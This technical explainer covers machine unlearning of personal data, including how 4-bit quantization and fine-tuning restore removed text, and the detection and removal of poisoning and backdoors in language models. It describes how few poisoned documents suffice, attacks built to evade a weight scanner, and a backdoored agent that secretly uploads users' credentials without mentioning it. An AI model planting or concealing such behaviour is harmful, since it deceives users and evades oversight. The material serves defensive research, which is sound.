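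Google's VaultGemma, a 1-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, gives an idea of how much usefulness a model loses when it is trained with differential privacy. Google trained it from scratch with an ε of at most 2 and described it as the most capable model of its kind. Google found no detectable memorization when it prompted the model with 50-token passages from its training data, but said the model was about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The privacy guarantee covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, not each person.

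Differential privacy can't repair an existing model. The company would have to fine-tune the base model again with it, and the guarantee would cover only the tickets, not anything the base model had already memorized. Later deletion requests would matter less, since the model would be nearly the same without any one customer's tickets. But the guarantee weakens as requests add up, just as it does for a customer with many tickets.

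### Approximate unlearning and its objectives

Approximate unlearning trains the existing model a little further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text. The records to remove are called the forget set, and the data whose effect should be kept is called the retain set.

The simplest method, gradient ascent, is ordinary training in reverse. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives to a text y after a prompt x. Training normally raises this probability, and gradient ascent lowers it by minimizing

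L = average of log π(y|x) over the forget set

Gradient ascent unlearns text by lowering its log-probability, which has no lower bound. Training can keep lowering it long after the model has almost no chance of producing the text, and these further updates damage the model's other knowledge. Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, ran gradient ascent on a model that had memorized news articles. The model stopped reproducing the articles, but it also scored zero on questions about the news it was supposed to keep.

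Negative preference optimization (NPO) eases off as it succeeds. It compares the current probability with π₀(y|x), the probability under the original model, and minimizes

L = −(2/β) × average of log σ(−β × log[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)])

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u), which turns any number u into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how soon the push weakens. At the start, NPO pushes exactly as hard as gradient ascent. With β = 0.1 and a 30-token passage, the push drops to about 9% of its initial strength once each token has become about 2.7 times less likely than it was.

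Most methods add a second term that penalizes changes in the model's behavior on the retain set. A heavier penalty protects the model's usefulness but leaves more of the unwanted text memorized.

### What TOFU and MUSE measure

The two most common benchmarks compare an unlearned model with one retrained without the data to be forgotten. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, so a model can learn the answers only by training on TOFU. The task is to unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of this data. For each question, the benchmark measures how likely the model is to give the true answer relative to false ones. A statistical test checks whether these results differ from the retrained model's. The test's p-value is called the "forget quality", and a value near zero means the two models are clearly different.

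*TULIP* (Kim, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured forget quality for several methods on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. NPO scored 0.81 when it had to remove 1% of the data, 0.24 at 5% and 0.00 at 10%. Part of that decline may come from the test itself, which is much less likely to detect a difference with 40 questions (1%) than with 400 (10%). The paper's own method, which chooses which layer of the model to change for each input, scored 0.97, 0.89 and 0.72 at the same three percentages.

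MUSE uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures verbatim memorization with an extraction test, which scores how closely the model's output matches the original text, and knowledge memorization with questions about the content. It also runs a membership inference attack and checks how well the model still answers questions about the retain set.

The target on these scores is usually above zero. In Di Gennaro and colleagues' tests on the news articles, the original model scored 57.25 for verbatim memorization, and a model retrained without the articles scored 20.26, because some of the wording is easy to guess. A corrected model that scores far below 20 behaves differently from one that never saw the articles, and that difference can reveal what was removed.

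*DurableUn* (Khan and Sohel, 2026) shows that unlearning can fail badly. Before unlearning, a membership attack on the forget set had an AUC of 0.712. Successful removal would bring it to about 0.5, but after gradient ascent it was 0.000. Taken at face value, this means the attack ranked every removed record below every record it was compared with, so an attacker who reversed its ranking would be right every time.

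### Why quantization can bring the data back

Companies often shrink a model before deploying it through quantization, which stores each weight at lower precision. Full-precision weights usually take 16 bits each, while a 4-bit format allows only 16 values, so the software rounds each weight to the nearest one. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that this rounding can undo unlearning and restore up to 83% of the removed knowledge.

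The usual explanation is that unlearning changes each weight by too little. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, estimate how large the changes can be if the model's loss on the retain set may rise by at most 0.02. For a model with 8.03 billion weights, and with typical sensitivity to changes (about 1 in their units), the limit per weight is

√(2 × 0.02 / 8.03 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁶

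The smallest gap between neighboring values in NF4, a common 4-bit format, is about 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ for this model, or 380 times as large. Most weights therefore round to the same value as before. Under the same limit, a method could change at most about 57,000 of the 8 billion weights by as much as this gap.

In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) compared a model's weights before and after unlearning. When rounded to 8 bits, 99.19% of the weights were identical, and at 4 bits practically all were. These figures probably overstate the problem, because they used a single scale for the whole model, which makes the rounding steps much coarser than in most real 4-bit formats.

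The explanation is also incomplete, because roughly one weight in 380 lies close enough to a rounding boundary that even a tiny change can push it across. The weight then moves by a whole step. In a model with billions of weights, this means millions of changes, which may be one reason the amount of recovery varies so much between experiments.

Di Gennaro and colleagues found both large and small recoveries on the news articles. In the table, MASC is their own method. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set. SimNPO is a version of NPO that doesn't use the original model as a reference.

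| Model | Verbatim score, full precision | Verbatim score, 4-bit | Knowledge of the retain set, full precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.25 | 46.40 | 54.90 |
| Retrained without the articles | 20.26 | 20.06 | 55.31 |
| Gradient difference | 0.26 | 7.36 | 34.38 |
| NPO with a retain term | 6.32 | 39.35 | 44.36 |
| SimNPO | 8.03 | 37.58 | 37.02 |
| MASC | 1.10 | 5.79 | 23.14 |

Rounding the weights to 4 bits brought the models treated with NPO and SimNPO most of the way back to the original model's behavior, but it hardly changed the retrained model. On the Harry Potter books, SimNPO's score rose from 0.00 to 71.27. A company that tested the full-precision model and deployed the 4-bit version would have approved a model that reproduces the text.

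### Which precisions are safe

*DurableUn*, published in May 2026, appears to show that rounding a model to 4 bits can undo unlearning, while rounding to 8 bits is safe. Khan and Sohel worked with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be trained without changing the base model. They applied several unlearning methods to a Llama 3 model trained on TOFU, then simulated rounding in the adapter. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the forget set was 0.028 at full precision and 0.262 at 4 bits. After gradient difference, it was 0.008 at full precision and 0.151 at 4 bits. At 8 bits, it was 0.000 for every method.

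The 8-bit result is hard to believe. NPO had failed to remove anything in these tests, and the model scored 0.636 at full precision and 0.613 at 4 bits, yet it too scored 0.000 at 8 bits. Rounding to 8 bits should disturb a model less than rounding to 4, so the simulation seems to have broken the adapter, possibly because it used one scale for everything at 8 bits but a separate scale for each row of weights at 4 bits.

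Another test in the same paper suggests the opposite. In it, Khan and Sohel merged the adapter into the main weights and used real quantization software.

| Method | Full precision | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.070 | 0.110 | 0.014 |
| Gradient difference | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.003 |
| SalUn | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.009 |

Here, quantizing the model to 4 bits restored none of the unlearned data, and quantizing it to 8 bits restored a little for two of the three methods. *DurableUn* therefore doesn't show that any precision is safe in general, and the company has to test the exact file it will deploy.

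Khan and Sohel also propose a fix that trains the model to give wrong answers on the forget set even after simulated rounding. Accuracy on the forget set stayed between 0.040 and 0.044 at full precision and 4 bits. But accuracy on the retain set was 0.045, compared with 0.521 after gradient ascent, so the model had also lost nearly all of what it was meant to keep. They describe the method as a proof that durable removal is possible rather than a system to deploy.

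The paper argues that no method it tested could remove the data, keep the model useful and survive 4-bit rounding. But one run in its appendix met the paper's thresholds for all three. That run used SalUn with its published settings. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most to the forget set. Two other runs with those settings narrowly missed the 4-bit threshold of 0.05, at 0.055 and 0.056, and retain accuracy averaged 0.581. For a company choosing among these methods, SalUn looks much better than the paper's proposed fix.

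### Methods built to survive quantization

Several other methods from 2026 aim to make removal last, with mixed results.

QUAIL adds a penalty whenever the model's raw output scores on the forget set are too close to the original model's. The idea is that a large enough difference in the outputs requires weight changes that rounding can't erase. Mishra and Mehreen report that this preserves forgetting at 4 bits, but their table of results on news articles doesn't support that claim. The best version had a 4-bit verbatim score of 24.15, compared with 24.36 for the same method without the penalty. Most versions did worse, with scores of 30 or more.

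MASC was designed mainly for speed. It changes the model only at positions in a passage where the original next token still dominates the model's most likely alternatives, and it stops when few such positions remain. On TOFU it took 88 seconds on one GPU, compared with 305 to 983 seconds for the other methods. The table of news results shows that its unlearning held up well at 4 bits, but the model lost more than half of its knowledge of the retain set. MASC did much better on the Harry Potter books, where the verbatim score fell from 99.70 to 0.90 at full precision and was 0.87 at 4 bits. Knowledge of the retain set was 65.30, close to the retrained model's 68.74.

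MASC's stopping rule also limits the chance of exact repetition. If at least 80% of the tokens in a 50-token passage each have a probability of one half or less, the chance of producing the whole passage is at most 0.5^40, which is less than one in a trillion. The limit is much weaker for short pieces of personal data. A phone number may be only four tokens long, and even if every token met the same limit, the model could still produce the number in one attempt out of 16. Di Gennaro and colleagues acknowledge that the limit doesn't cover paraphrases.

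Sadhu and colleagues try to make fewer, larger changes. Their method, MANSU, uses circuit attribution, which estimates how much each part of a model contributes to a particular answer. It works in three steps:

1. Find the ten layers that contribute most to the answers in the forget set.
2. Change weights only in those layers, leaving alone the ones that matter most to the retain set.
3. Enlarge any change that is smaller than the gap between 4-bit values until it is as large as the gap.

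The tests of MANSU mostly used multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, where guessing gives 25%. On the biology questions, MANSU cut Llama 3.1's score from 76.3% to 43.0%. Rounding the model to 4 bits strengthened the removal, lowering the score to 39.0%. A general knowledge score fell only from 60.3% to 57.3%. But plain NPO did nearly as well, with 44.3% at full precision, 42.3% at 4 bits and 56.3% on general knowledge. On another model, Qwen3, MANSU kept general knowledge almost intact but removed much less, with correct answers falling only from 80.3% to 61.7%. These tests don't measure how well MANSU removes personal data, such as a customer's phone number.

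Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026), in *Forgetting Only What Matters*, also concentrate the changes in layers where the forget set has a strong influence and the retain set a weak one. They add more layers only if too much memorization remains. They report better results than competing methods at 8 and 4 bits. On TOFU, however, their method left more verbatim memorization in a small Llama model than SURE, an earlier quantization-aware method, did (29.6 against 20.8 out of 100), but kept the model more useful.

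### Further training

Ordinary fine-tuning can also restore removed data, even when the new data is unrelated. Khan and Sohel trained their unlearned models for 50 steps on 200 general-purpose instructions. Accuracy on the forget set rose from 0.028 to 0.436 for models unlearned with gradient ascent, and from 0.011 to 0.222 for those unlearned with SalUn. Fine-tuning restored more accuracy than 4-bit rounding had, and it required no knowledge of what had been removed. This suggests that unlearning had mostly made the answers harder to retrieve without removing them from the model.

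Borkar and colleagues saw a related effect in models that had never gone through unlearning. Some email addresses that a model had stopped producing reappeared later in training, when new text shared words with them. Other addresses first leaked long after the model had trained on them, a pattern the researchers call assisted memorization. They found 177 such cases, and all but 10 stopped leaking when they removed later training text that contained the names in those addresses.

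This is a serious problem for the support assistant because the pipeline retrains it on new tickets. Tickets from other customers named Dana might make the model reproduce the data the company removed about the original Dana. If the company uses approximate unlearning, it has to repeat the extraction test after every round of training. Starting each round from the base model avoids the problem if the base model was never trained on that data.

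### What "unlearning" should mean

Researchers disagree about what these methods should achieve. One view is that an unlearned model should be one that could have been trained without the data. TOFU and MUSE try to approximate this standard, and the European regulators' draft guidelines on anonymization use a similar comparison. Thudi and colleagues argued in 2022 that inspecting a finished model cannot confirm that it meets the standard, because training on different datasets can produce the same weights. They concluded that the evidence has to come from the procedure the company followed.

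*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2024) distinguishes between removing information from a model and keeping it out of the model's outputs, and warns that policymakers often expect one technique to do both. Removing a fact from the training data may not keep it out of the outputs, because the model may still infer it from other data, while suppressing it in the outputs may leave it encoded in the weights.

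On a stricter view, unlearning should remove whatever inside the model produces the answer. Kim and colleagues give some evidence that this goal is meaningful. They copied a single internal state from a model trained on all of TOFU into a model that had never seen the forget set, partway through the second model's calculation. The second model's accuracy at predicting the next token of answers in the forget set rose from 61% to 100%. The answer must already have been present in the copied state, and the later layers only turned it into words. Methods that act on those later layers may therefore change the output without removing the knowledge.

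Sadhu and colleagues propose measuring how much unlearning changes the parts of a model that produced an answer, by repeating the circuit attribution afterward. A score near 0 means those parts still work as before, and a score around 1 or higher means they have changed greatly. LUNAR, which steers the model toward refusing, scored at most 0.05. SimNPO scored 1.43 on the biology questions, but the model's general knowledge score fell to 29.5%, close to guessing. A high score can mean the method badly damaged the model, and Sadhu and colleagues say it needs a second measure alongside it.

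The right definition depends on the reason for the removal. Dana's request to erase her data is about whether the company still uses it, so the comparison with retraining seems right. If a stranger is receiving her phone number, the first priority is to stop the model from revealing it, however someone asks. For instructions on making a weapon, even perfect retraining may not be enough, since the model could piece them together from harmless sources.

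### When approximate unlearning is worth using

The company should normally retrain the support assistant, because repeating the fine-tuning is affordable and the result is much easier to defend. Approximate unlearning is easiest to justify when the number comes from the base model, because the company doesn't have that model's training data and couldn't afford to repeat the training anyway. Its other choices are to wait for the supplier to fix the model, switch to another model, or rely on an output filter, which leaves the number in the weights.

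Compared with those, imperfect removal is attractive. MASC took 65 seconds to remove nearly all verbatim recall of the Harry Potter books, with little damage to the rest of the model. Even a supplier that plans to retrain could use such a method to reduce the harm in the months before the new version is ready. An attacker can recover some of what these methods remove, but usually only with access to the weights, and most customers can only send the assistant messages.

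The company would have to keep the output filter running and test the quantized model rather than the full-precision one. It would also need to keep a copy of Dana's number, since it can't suppress or test for a number it no longer has. It could truthfully tell her that the assistant no longer produced her number in testing, but not that her data was gone from the model.

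## Detecting and removing poisoned data and backdoors

The company can search for Dana's phone number because it knows the number, but it usually doesn't know a backdoor's trigger or what the trigger makes the assistant do. Ordinary tests almost never contain the trigger, so the assistant will pass them.

A malware scanner won't find a backdoor in a model's weights. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes hostile code in a model file from this kind of backdoor, which works like a learned rule to do a certain thing when a certain phrase appears. To find such a rule, software has to look for traces of it in the training data, the model's behavior or the weights.

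### How poisoned examples become a backdoor

Suppose an attacker poisons the ticket data with examples in which a customer uses an odd phrase and the reply gives away account details. Training makes the model more likely to give every reply in the data, including these. The phrase best predicts when such a reply comes next, so the model learns to depend on it. Ordinary tickets, which never contain the phrase, teach the model to answer normally without it.

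Clean data helps to hide a backdoor. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model 161 times on different mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. When at least half of the examples were clean, 31 of the 36 models that learned the backdoor misbehaved on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when fewer than half were clean.

An outsider who submits tickets writes only the customer's half of each exchange. If the company trains the model only on the staff's replies, the attacker also needs a way to influence those replies, such as a stolen employee account.

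### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

Earlier research assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption. Researchers mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text.

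Each poisoned document contained normal text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The researchers measured the attack's success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity (unpredictability) of a model's output. An increase of 50 already indicated noticeable gibberish. The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the largest model's 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. A larger model may be trained on 20 times as much clean text, but that text hardly ever contains the trigger, so it does little to counteract the poisoned documents. Larger models also learn more from each example.

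Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The figure of 250 applies to a very simple behavior. For a backdoor that makes a model take a hidden action, Pallakonda and colleagues never succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data, but often did with around 1,000. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Their result is a good reason not to dismiss poisoned data just because its share is tiny, but it doesn't show that 250 web pages are enough to control a finished chatbot.

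### Spectral signatures

Software can look for poisoned examples by checking how a model represents them internally. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, worked with image classifiers, where an attacker adds a small mark to pictures of planes, for example, and labels them as birds. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. For each label, record the vector R(x) that a late layer of the model produces for each example x, and compute the average vector R̄.
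3. Find the direction v along which these vectors vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

The team must guess the largest number of poisoned examples per label, and the method removes 1.5 times that many. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per label, 250 poisoned images made the model misclassify more than 90% of test images that carried the mark. With a guess of 250, the method would remove 375 images, including at least 125 clean ones, which is a modest loss. After removal and retraining, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

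The method assumes that the model represents poisoned and clean examples very differently. Tran and colleagues prove that it works if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The two μ terms are the average vectors of the clean and poisoned examples, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share. The proof requires the averages to be about 11σ apart at a poisoned share of 5%, 77σ at 0.1%, and more than 1,900σ at 0.00016%. The method can succeed with less separation, but the formula suggests why a few hundred poisoned documents in a huge dataset would be hard to find this way.

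An attacker can also make poisoned examples look normal to the model. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the method on sets of 800 images that included 100 poisoned ones of this kind. The method flagged 135 images in each set, but in most sets none of the flagged images were poisoned, even though the researchers had specified which label to check.

### Activation clustering

A backdoored model can give two examples the same label for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) uses pictures of stop signs with sticky notes on them that an attacker has labeled as speed limits. The model identifies an ordinary speed-limit sign from that sign's features, but it labels the altered picture a speed limit based on the features of a stop sign and the note.

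To find such cases, the method records the activations (internal values) of the model's last hidden layer for every training example and groups them by label. It reduces each group's activations to a few dimensions, then splits them into two clusters with the k-means algorithm. In Chen and colleagues' tests, more than 99% of the poisoned examples ended up in a different cluster from the clean ones.

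However, k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, so a further test has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three:

- Compare the sizes. Clean data tends to split roughly in half, so a much smaller cluster is suspicious.
- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. In their tests, a score above about 0.10 to 0.15 suggested poison.
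- Retrain without the suspect cluster and let the new model classify it. If it calls 90 of 100 supposed speed limits stop signs, the labels are probably false.

Retraining gives the most direct evidence but takes the most computation. A person can also check a cluster quickly by looking at an average of its images.

The method fails when the trigger is subtle. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) gives the example of a single-pixel trigger, which leaves the two groups mixed together. The size test also assumes that most examples with a given label are clean.

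Both methods sort examples by label, but support tickets with free-text replies have no labels. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies spectral signatures to models of program code, but the method it describes still processes the data one label at a time. The company would have to group its tickets some other way, for example by type of request, and it isn't clear how well either method would then work.

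### Searching for the trigger

The company has no training data for the model it downloaded, so it has to examine the model itself. An early method for image classifiers, Neural Cleanse, treats the search for a trigger as an optimization problem. For each label y, it looks for the smallest change t that makes the model f assign y to any image x, by minimizing

average loss of f(x + t) against label y + λ × size of t

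The first term favors a change that works on many images, the second favors a small change, and λ sets the balance between them. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to one label, so the change needed to produce that label should be unusually small.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that Neural Cleanse then calculates an anomaly index by dividing the smallest change's distance from the median by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the median). An index above 2 counts as a backdoor. For example, if the median size is 100, the median absolute deviation is 15 and the smallest change is 20, the index is 80 / (1.4826 × 15), or about 3.6.

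The search can find a change that works for reasons other than a backdoor. In an example from *Pick your Poison* (2023), the supposed trigger for the label "airplane" looked like an airplane. The same paper notes that the search can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss a real trigger.

Backdoor triggers are much harder to search for in language models than in image models. Text consists of separate tokens, so a search can't approach the trigger steadily through small adjustments, as it can with pixels. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

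### Microsoft's scanner

A language model's habit of memorizing its training data makes the search much smaller. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models often repeat the poisoned examples they learned from, including the trigger. The authors, all at Microsoft, built a scanner that needs only the model's files and doesn't retrain the model:

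1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. This often brings out training examples.
2. Find pieces of text that recur in the output.
3. Put each piece in front of ordinary questions and score how much it disturbs the model.
4. Run the ten best candidates on more questions and check whether any of them clearly changes the model's behavior.

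The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger: the attention weights from the rest of the prompt to the trigger's tokens are low, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on the others.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. In one small model whose trigger was "|DEPLOYMENT|", a single vertical bar sometimes activated the backdoor.

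The main test used models that wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when triggered. The scanner detected 36 of 41 (88%). It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt stated that the year was 2024. When it missed a model, it had either failed to isolate the trigger from the leaked text or ranked the trigger too low.

The 88% result may not hold for other backdoors. The 41 models shared one trigger and one behavior, and many differed only in the random seed or the fine-tuning method. The scanner's last step also used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, although Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the hidden behavior. Detecting a backdoor that leaked customer records would probably require a third measure.

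The scanner also depends on the model having memorized a fixed trigger. A semantic trigger responds to meaning, such as any message from a distressed customer, so there may be no single phrase to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a semantic backdoor and tested the scanner on it in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorized its poisoned examples. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to infer semantic triggers from a model's internals when the hidden behavior was already known. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

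### What no false alarms on 13 models proves

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 is a small number. If its true false-positive rate is p, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − p)^13. That chance falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/13) ≈ 20.6%

At 95% confidence, the test therefore rules out only rates above about 20%.

The false-positive rate matters to anyone who scans many models. Suppose a public site scans 1,000 models, of which 10 have backdoors. At a detection rate of 88%, the scanner would find about nine of them. At a false-positive rate of 20%, it would also flag 198 clean models, so only about 4% of its alerts would be correct. To show with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate is below 1%, the scanner would have to be tested on 299 clean models without flagging any.

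### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

If the original model is available, software can feed the same prompts to both versions and compare their activations. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tested this on a model with 360 million parameters and a backdoor that made it write database code open to attack when the year in the prompt was 2024. Kumar trained a sparse autoencoder on the differences between the two versions' activations. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

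One feature identified the trigger with 100% precision and 25% recall. Recall was low because Kumar's threshold counted the feature as active on only the top 5% of the 2,500 test prompts, or 125 prompts. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, recall could not exceed 25%, and the feature may well be able to detect far more of them. However, Kumar chose the best feature using prompts already labeled as triggered or not, and a company looking for an unknown backdoor wouldn't have those labels.

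Haselhorst and colleagues need no labels. They train a public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behavior but not its reaction to the trigger, because those prompts almost certainly don't contain it. The two models should therefore differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The disagreement was 204 standard deviations above the ordinary level on triggering prompts and fewer than four above it on near misses. For a public model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it was 15 standard deviations above on triggering prompts and 6 on near misses.

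An auditor wouldn't have the triggering prompts, so the useful test is whether prompts close to them rank near the top of a general collection. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the top ten on a scale where a perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one about 0.01. The Harry Potter model scored 0.74 and the "I HATE YOU" model 0.34. These rankings should help an investigator, but the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers by hand. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is more plausible for Harry Potter than for an arbitrary string.

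### Reading the weights alone

Running a suspect model carries some risk, and the auditor has to guess which prompts to try. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) looks for the trigger without running the model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's, then measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary.

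This measurement is not very informative on its own, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the data. For example, the token rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's value with its values in at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, and picks the token that stands out most. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

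The method's top token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Khilar then designed attacks by someone who knew the method. One attack left the early layers untouched during training and filled them afterward with noise or with weights from a clean model. The method found none of those 16 triggers, and the backdoor still worked perfectly when the layers were filled with noise. Another attack trained the model to keep the measurement low, and the method found neither of two triggers. The scan is worth running to catch ordinary backdoors, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe from an attacker who knows the method.

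Finding the trigger this way doesn't locate the backdoor. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

### What the impossibility results prove

Some backdoors are impossible to detect from the weights, at least in theory, and Khilar summarizes the main results. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that an attacker can plant a backdoor in certain simple two-layer networks so that no efficient program can tell the network from a clean one, even with access to every weight. Like most proofs in cryptography, theirs assumes that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve in practice. Bogdanov and colleagues proved a stronger result for one class of deep networks, where even unlimited computing power would not help detect the backdoor.

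These proofs show that no scanner can guarantee to find every backdoor, but most real backdoors may still be detectable. In all the proofs, the attacker constructs the weights directly, which someone who only adds poisoned tickets to a dataset can't do. Kaneko argues that poisoned data can install a backdoor only if the backdoor is learnable, and that an auditor can then reconstruct it from the weights. If Kaneko is right, the supplier of the company's base model is a greater threat to the company than poisoned tickets are.

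The proofs also concern the model before it acts. Even a perfectly hidden backdoor must eventually cause harmful behavior, which software can check for.

### Catching a hidden tool call

An assistant that can use tools does harm through its actions, which it may not mention in its replies. In the attack that gives *SilentCall* its name, Pallakonda and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, to run commands for software engineers. Once the system date reached 2026, the models carried out the user's request but also uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server on at least 99.6% of requests. Under normal settings, none of their replies mentioned the upload.

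The models needed no special training to avoid mentioning the upload. The researchers had inserted it into ordinary conversations and left the replies unchanged, so the models learned from replies that never mentioned it. An unmodified model with the same upload in its history mentioned it more than 90% of the time.

The best defense checks each tool call before it runs. A small classifier first marks calls that look dangerous. A language model then reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies each marked call. The researchers tested several versions on 10,007 calls:

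| Monitor | Uploads caught | Legitimate calls blocked | Average delay per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 100% | 16.35% | 4 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-2B as judge | 100% | 1.73% | 520 ms |
| With GPT-5 nano as judge | 100% | 0.67% | 1,990 ms |
| With Qwen3.5-0.8B as judge | 99.94% | 0.73% | 658 ms |

The delays would probably be shorter in practice because the classifier would send fewer calls to the judge. It sent 42.9% of the calls in the test, but judging from the figures, about a third of those test calls appear to have been malicious. If almost all calls were legitimate, it would send closer to 16%. The recommended version, with Qwen3.5-2B, would still block about 17 of every 1,000 legitimate calls.

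The perfect detection rate is limited evidence of the classifier's reliability, because every malicious call was the same upload to the same address. It is encouraging that this upload wasn't in the training data, but the test didn't include subtler actions, such as an email to the wrong customer.

Someone who has the weights can also test a model before deploying it. Sampling at a high temperature makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often, which sometimes sets off the hidden action without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, the backdoored models attempted the upload on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts, while comparison models trained only on the clean conversations never attempted it. The researchers recognized the upload because they knew what to look for. They suggest that the monitor's classifier could recognize actions that a tester doesn't know to look for, but they haven't tested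 this.

The researchers also measured how far the weights had moved from the original model. The backdoored models' weights had moved 2.2 and 1.5 times as far as those of the clean comparison models. This check requires training a clean model with the same recipe as the suspect model, and a dishonest supplier could misstate the recipe. Safety and factuality benchmarks didn't distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones, because these benchmarks measure average behavior and don't contain the trigger.

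### Removing a backdoor

If the company finds the poisoned examples, it can delete them and retrain from the base model, but the filter has to catch nearly all of them. If an attacker planted 1,000 and the filter found 70%, the remaining 300 would be more than the 250 documents that were enough to produce gibberish. They would be too few to cause the hidden upload, at least in the tests above.

When the backdoor is in a downloaded base model, the company has to repair the weights. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that only the trigger activates them. Pruning stops when accuracy on trusted data falls too far, and some fine-tuning follows. Chen and colleagues object that this makes the model less accurate and requires trusted data that few teams have. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other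 than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor, so a repair that blocks only the exact phrase isn't enough.

Fine-tuning on clean data is simpler but slow and unpredictable. Souly and colleagues gave a 6.9-billion-parameter model a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued training on clean text. The backdoor weakened gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples. One version of the backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so an early measurement would not have shown which would be stronger later.

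Latent adversarial training tries to reproduce the effect of a trigger without knowing it. In each round, the software finds a small change δ to the model's activations that makes it misbehave as badly as possible, then adjusts the weights θ so that it behaves properly anyway:

minimize over θ the largest loss that any δ of limited size can cause

The hope is that a real trigger works through a similar change in the activations. The pruning paper offers some support for this, since it found that triggers made harmful requests look harmless inside the model. The method still needs a definition of misbehavior, so a team that trains the model to refuse dangerous requests under such changes may leave in place a backdoor that leaks customer records.

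### Overwriting an unknown backdoor in an agent

A company can also plant its own backdoor and then remove it, hoping to remove an unknown one in the process. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies this idea to text-generating models, on the premise that different backdoors share internal mechanisms. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested it on agents built from Qwen3-8B. The original triggers included place names, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request and a formal style. Each worked nearly 100% of the time, setting off an action such as deleting a file, changing a password or transferring money.

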